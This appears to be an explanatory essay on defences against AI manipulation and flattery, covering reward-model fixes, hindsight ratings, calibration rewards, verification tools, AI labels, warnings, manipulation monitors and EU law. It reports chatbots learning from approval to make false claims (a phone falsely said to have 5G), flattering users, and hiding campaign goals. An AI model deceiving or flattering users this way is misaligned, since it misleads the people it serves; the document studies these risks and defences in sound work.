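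By 2026, developers had begun to use probes to monitor real conversations, though the best-documented example concerns cyberattacks, not manipulation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. They designed new probes that handled long inputs better, and their work informed the probes Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini. Long inputs matter at least as much for manipulation, because a chatbot can build trust over many messages that each look harmless alone. Manipulation is also harder to label than a request for help with a cyberattack, and a probe can't be more reliable than the labels people use to train and test it.

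## Defences in training, for readers and in law

Changing what a model is rewarded for in training is the most promising defence because it can improve every answer at once, whereas readers have to check each answer separately. However, the developer has to spend money to do this and sometimes loses approval.

### Rewarding checked accuracy

A developer can fact-check a model's drafts during training and subtract a penalty for each inaccurate one. In the earlier example, shoppers approved 70% of inaccurate drafts and 50% of accurate ones, so an inaccurate draft earned 0.2 more approvals on average. Suppose an automatic checker flags 60% of the inaccurate drafts and, by mistake, 10% of the accurate ones. Accurate drafts then earn more if

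penalty × (0.6 − 0.1) > 0.2

which means a penalty above 0.4. If the checker catches only 30% of the inaccurate drafts, the penalty has to exceed 1, which is more than a shopper's approval is worth. Such a heavy penalty would also push the model away from true claims that the checker often flags, such as claims about recent events.

In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, such a penalty removed more than half of the prohibited tactics, but also much of the gain in persuasiveness. A truth constraint is easier to apply because it is only an instruction, but training on approval can weaken it.

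### Removing style from the reward

If an audit shows that a reward model favours flattery or length, the developer can correct it before using it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on answers with exaggerated styles, then fine-tuned them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. After the correction, the models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so the correction seems to have done little harm to their general performance.

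This removes some of the reward for credibility cues, but it doesn't add a reward for truth. Suppose the store's assistant writes "yes, it has 5G" and "no, it doesn't" in equally plain words. Shoppers who can't check will still prefer the yes, and a reward model trained on their choices will score it higher.

### Collecting ratings after the outcome

A developer can wait to ask shoppers to rate a chatbot until they have found out whether the phone they bought has 5G. *RLHS* uses this idea, and its chatbots earned better ratings from people who had learned how their purchases turned out.

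Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing what a rating depends on in each case. Simplified, the comparison is:

immediate rating = sum of (probability the shopper gives each outcome × its value)

hindsight rating = sum of (actual probability of each outcome × its value)

The assistant can raise the immediate rating just by changing what the shopper believes. Suppose a phone with 5G is worth 1 to the shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the assistant confidently claims that a phone without 5G has it, the shopper is 95% sure this is true and expects a value of 0.9, but with hindsight the value is −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper doesn't buy the phone and the value is 0 in both ratings. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer but a lower hindsight rating.

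Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what happened after each purchase. In their theory, even if the simulation contains mistakes, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as its words can't influence the simulated outcome.

The researchers also scored how well each purchase served the 200 participants in their study. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $250 when $200 would have been enough scored 0.8. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than the score for buying nothing, while those who used the chatbot trained on hindsight averaged 0.43.

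The improvement carried over to other subjects, although the training data contained only shopping conversations. Sycophancy hardly changed, but on a set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44 (higher is better), the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

The measured drawback was tiny, since people's first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differed. A larger drawback is that the method suits only some kinds of advice. A store learns about returns within weeks, but the effects of bad pension advice may take decades to appear, and someone who has changed their mind about immigration may never get a result to rate. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only for outcomes that a model can predict reasonably well.

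### Training models to sound as sure as they should

A developer can also train a model to state how likely it is to be right, and reward it for being well calibrated. Among answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. One suitable reward is:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the average reward works out as:

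p² − (c − p)²

Suppose a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence, c. If its chance of being right is p, its average reward is p² − (p − c)². This is highest when c equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 95% earns 0.24. The p² term also favours the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

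This reward requires an answer key. Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models give confident answers higher scores, tried two methods that don't need one. One teaches the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during training according to whether an answer scores better or worse than recent ones. Both methods reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in two small models, and the models otherwise performed about as well as they did after ordinary PPO. But both rely on a reward model to judge answers. If the reward model can't recognise a false answer, the language model will learn to be confident about whatever people approve of.

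In some of the datasets that Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed, people preferred answers that expressed no uncertainty, so a company that trains its model for calibration may get lower ratings than a competitor that doesn't.

### Giving readers a way to check

Readers can check a chatbot's answers. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether a verification tool helps when a chatbot gives false health advice. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and got a false answer. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

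The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was (low or high) and what help people had with checking:

- no verification tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before continuing.

People found the false advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to the "negative machine heuristic", the tendency to assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't notice emotions. The conversational assistant seemed less like a machine, so this assumption had less effect.

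In a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the option. Those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone given it had to click. But a compulsory check on every answer would soon annoy people, who might then click without reading.

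Half of the people didn't check the advice about cancer, which is a poor result, and even fewer may check in ordinary use, when nobody has just asked them to test a new product. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that prompts to verify AI search results didn't make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to check information they already doubted, and less likely to check when the answer cited highly credible sources. Readers will therefore tend to check a model's answers less if it has learned to sound trustworthy, which makes them less likely to find its errors.

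### Labels saying that AI wrote the text

Labels require no effort from readers, which is one reason lawmakers like them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy that few people had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

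Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made almost no difference to how much the messages persuaded them. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a plausible range of about −1.7 to 2. The label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

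Some earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But people's opinion of an argument can differ from its effect on them. In another experiment in the survey, an AI label made the source seem less competent but didn't change how people rated the advice or whether they intended to use it.

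A label might matter more in a live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI that was campaigning for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

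The label alone had no meaningful effect on opinions, probably because people learned nothing new from it. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. It also made people think less of the campaign and favour stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason not to reveal its instructions voluntarily.

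### Warnings before and during a conversation

A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion without revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a short general warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants then discussed a political issue with an AI that tried to change their view. Also telling some of them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

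Other researchers have built assistants that monitor a conversation and alert the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM marked manipulative replies from the third one onward, highlighted the relevant words and explained the chatbot's possible goal.

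Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a browser tool with an animated dog that alerts people to manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot whose replies included planned manipulation. The tool either briefed people before the chat or alerted them during it, and some people also had to write a response.

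| Defence | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI label in a chat (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions (same experiment) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| General warning beforehand (Orchinik and Rand) | 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Flags during the chat (Smith and colleagues) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
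| Alerts during the chat (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | People followed 71.7% of manipulative recommendations | 53.7% |

The figure for the general warning depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and strategy and then combined them, which gave a reduction of 48%. When they combined the results in points instead, the warning reduced the change in opinion by only 2.1 points. The AI also usually argued against people's initial opinions. People who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even without persuasion, so some of the 8.4 points probably isn't due to persuasion.

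DISARM had the largest effect, but it could read the plan in which the manipulative chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, an advantage no real product would have. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels for 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that accurate flags can protect people, but not that anyone can produce them.

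AI Watchdog used only the text and had a weaker result. Only the simple alerts during the chat had a significant effect; briefing people beforehand and requiring a written response did not. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The alerts didn't make people better at reporting manipulation, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. People were least likely to flag sycophancy (4%) and most likely to go along with it (77%).

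Warnings against flattery seem to fail even when people believe them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a second version of the banner added that this can damage relationships. Both banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but neither made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

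The political warnings may have worked better because people could discount an argument once they knew the AI was taking a side. Someone told that their behaviour was reasonable has less to argue with, and probably wants to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the banners didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for. Fixing the model looks like a more promising defence against flattery than warning the user.

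Assistants can also answer misleading text directly, as in the corrective conversations that reversed the effects of AI-promoted conspiracy theories. But people may come to depend on this help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI helped people reject false news but didn't make them better at spotting it on their own over four weeks. People whose AI asked guiding questions tended to do better without help, while those whose AI compared the news with known facts tended to do worse. These are correlations, so people who were worse at spotting false news may have asked for more fact-checking.

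### Distrust of true text

A warning can reduce belief in false text by making people more suspicious of everything. Suppose that without a warning, people believe 70 of 100 true headlines and 50 of 100 false ones. One warning reduces the number of false headlines they believe to 35 and leaves the number of true ones at 70. A different warning also reduces the false headlines to 35, but reduces the true ones to 55. A study that tested only false headlines would rate the two warnings equally, even though the first made people more discerning and the second mostly made them more suspicious.

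Researchers have argued for years about whether "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them, helps people tell true from false or mainly makes them more sceptical of everything. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used five short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, and other researchers have used games in which players spread fake news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing one such game mainly made people rate all posts as less true, and improved their ability to tell true from false little, if at all. An earlier re-analysis of five experiments had reached the same conclusion.

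However, the largest analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general. These results may not apply to chatbots, which, unlike headlines, can adapt their arguments to the reader.

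The chatbot studies provide much less evidence about this risk. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning. In the DISARM experiment, general trust fell whether or not people saw the flags, but those who saw them lost more faith that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart. In both studies, and in those by Liao and Sundar and by Ibrahim and colleagues, every participant talked to an AI that was trying to influence them or giving false information, so these experiments can't show whether the defences would also make people reject good advice from an honest AI.

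If a general warning halves the effect of all persuasion, it would also halve the benefit of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Revealing a chatbot's instructions is more selective, because an honest assistant has no hidden goal to reveal. But this works only if the operator reports the instructions truthfully, and it doesn't help when a model has learned from approval data to mislead people without being instructed to.

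### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work without a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
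2. **Distortion of behaviour.** The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. **A different decision.** People therefore make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The table applies these conditions to an advertisement by a model trained on clicks and to a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users.

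| Condition | Ad falsely claims that a phone has 5G | Chatbot praises a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met, because the claim is deceptive | Arguable, because nobody chose to make the chatbot manipulative |
| Distortion of behaviour | Met for shoppers who rely on the claim | Probably met if the praise keeps the user from weighing the risks |
| A different decision | Met if the shopper needed 5G | Hard to prove, because the user already had the plan |
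| Significant harm | Probably not met, because the loss is small | Met if the user is likely to become seriously ill |

The phone ad would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a), though an ad for a fake cancer treatment might not be. EU consumer law suits the phone ad better because it already prohibits misleading advertising without requiring significant harm. An ad that wins clicks with catchy but true wording would also not meet the prohibition's first condition. According to the AI Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

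A developer who trains the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can't safely assume that good intentions are a defence, despite the word "purposefully". The second condition covers effects as well as aims, and the preamble says that the developer doesn't need to have intended significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback.

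It is nearly impossible to prove that one user would have decided differently. Because the article also covers groups of people, a regulator could instead rely on an experiment that compares users of the chatbot with users of a less flattering version. The company has little reason to run such an experiment.

In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

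### Transparency duties in December 2026

Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, for example with watermarks. Those who use AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

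These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. The firm puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

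The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with these obligations. When it published the guidelines on July 20, the European Commission (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The obligations themselves could take effect before the guidelines were adopted.

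In the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen says one purpose of the guidelines is to help citizens "know when they are interacting with AI". Labels can do that even if they don't make people harder to persuade. But Article 50 doesn't require a company to disclose its chatbot's goal, which is the disclosure that reduced persuasion in the UK experiment.

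Disclosure may not be enough for commercial chatbots either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found that 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when it appeared in ordinary search results. When a chatbot placed sponsored products first without promoting them, the figure was 26.8%, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The paper concluded that disclosures modelled on those in online shops appeared insufficient to help shoppers notice this persuasion.

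### Rules for the most capable models

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

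The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Long conversations and influence that people can't detect are particular concerns because they could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Developers who sign the safety chapter must evaluate their models for this risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and reduce it if a model exceeds that level. The definition clearly covers a covert political campaign, but probably not a shopping assistant that has drifted into overstating its products, even if it misleads millions of people, because nobody is distorting their beliefs strategically.

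Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the threshold puts into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. Like the code, the threshold concerns severe harm, so a model could become noticeably more misleading in everyday use without reaching it.

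OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The version of April 15, 2025 dropped persuasion. Under that version, OpenAI tracked a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

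This is defensible because a framework meant to prevent catastrophes may not be the best place for a harm that usually builds up slowly, and most of the opinion changes in experiments fade within months. But usage rules don't measure whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, and investigators can find misuse only after it has begun. They also look for customers who break the rules, so they could miss a model that misleads customers who follow them.

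Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Keeping persuasion in the framework probably wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how convincing a model's arguments were, and the update's main fault was agreeing too much.
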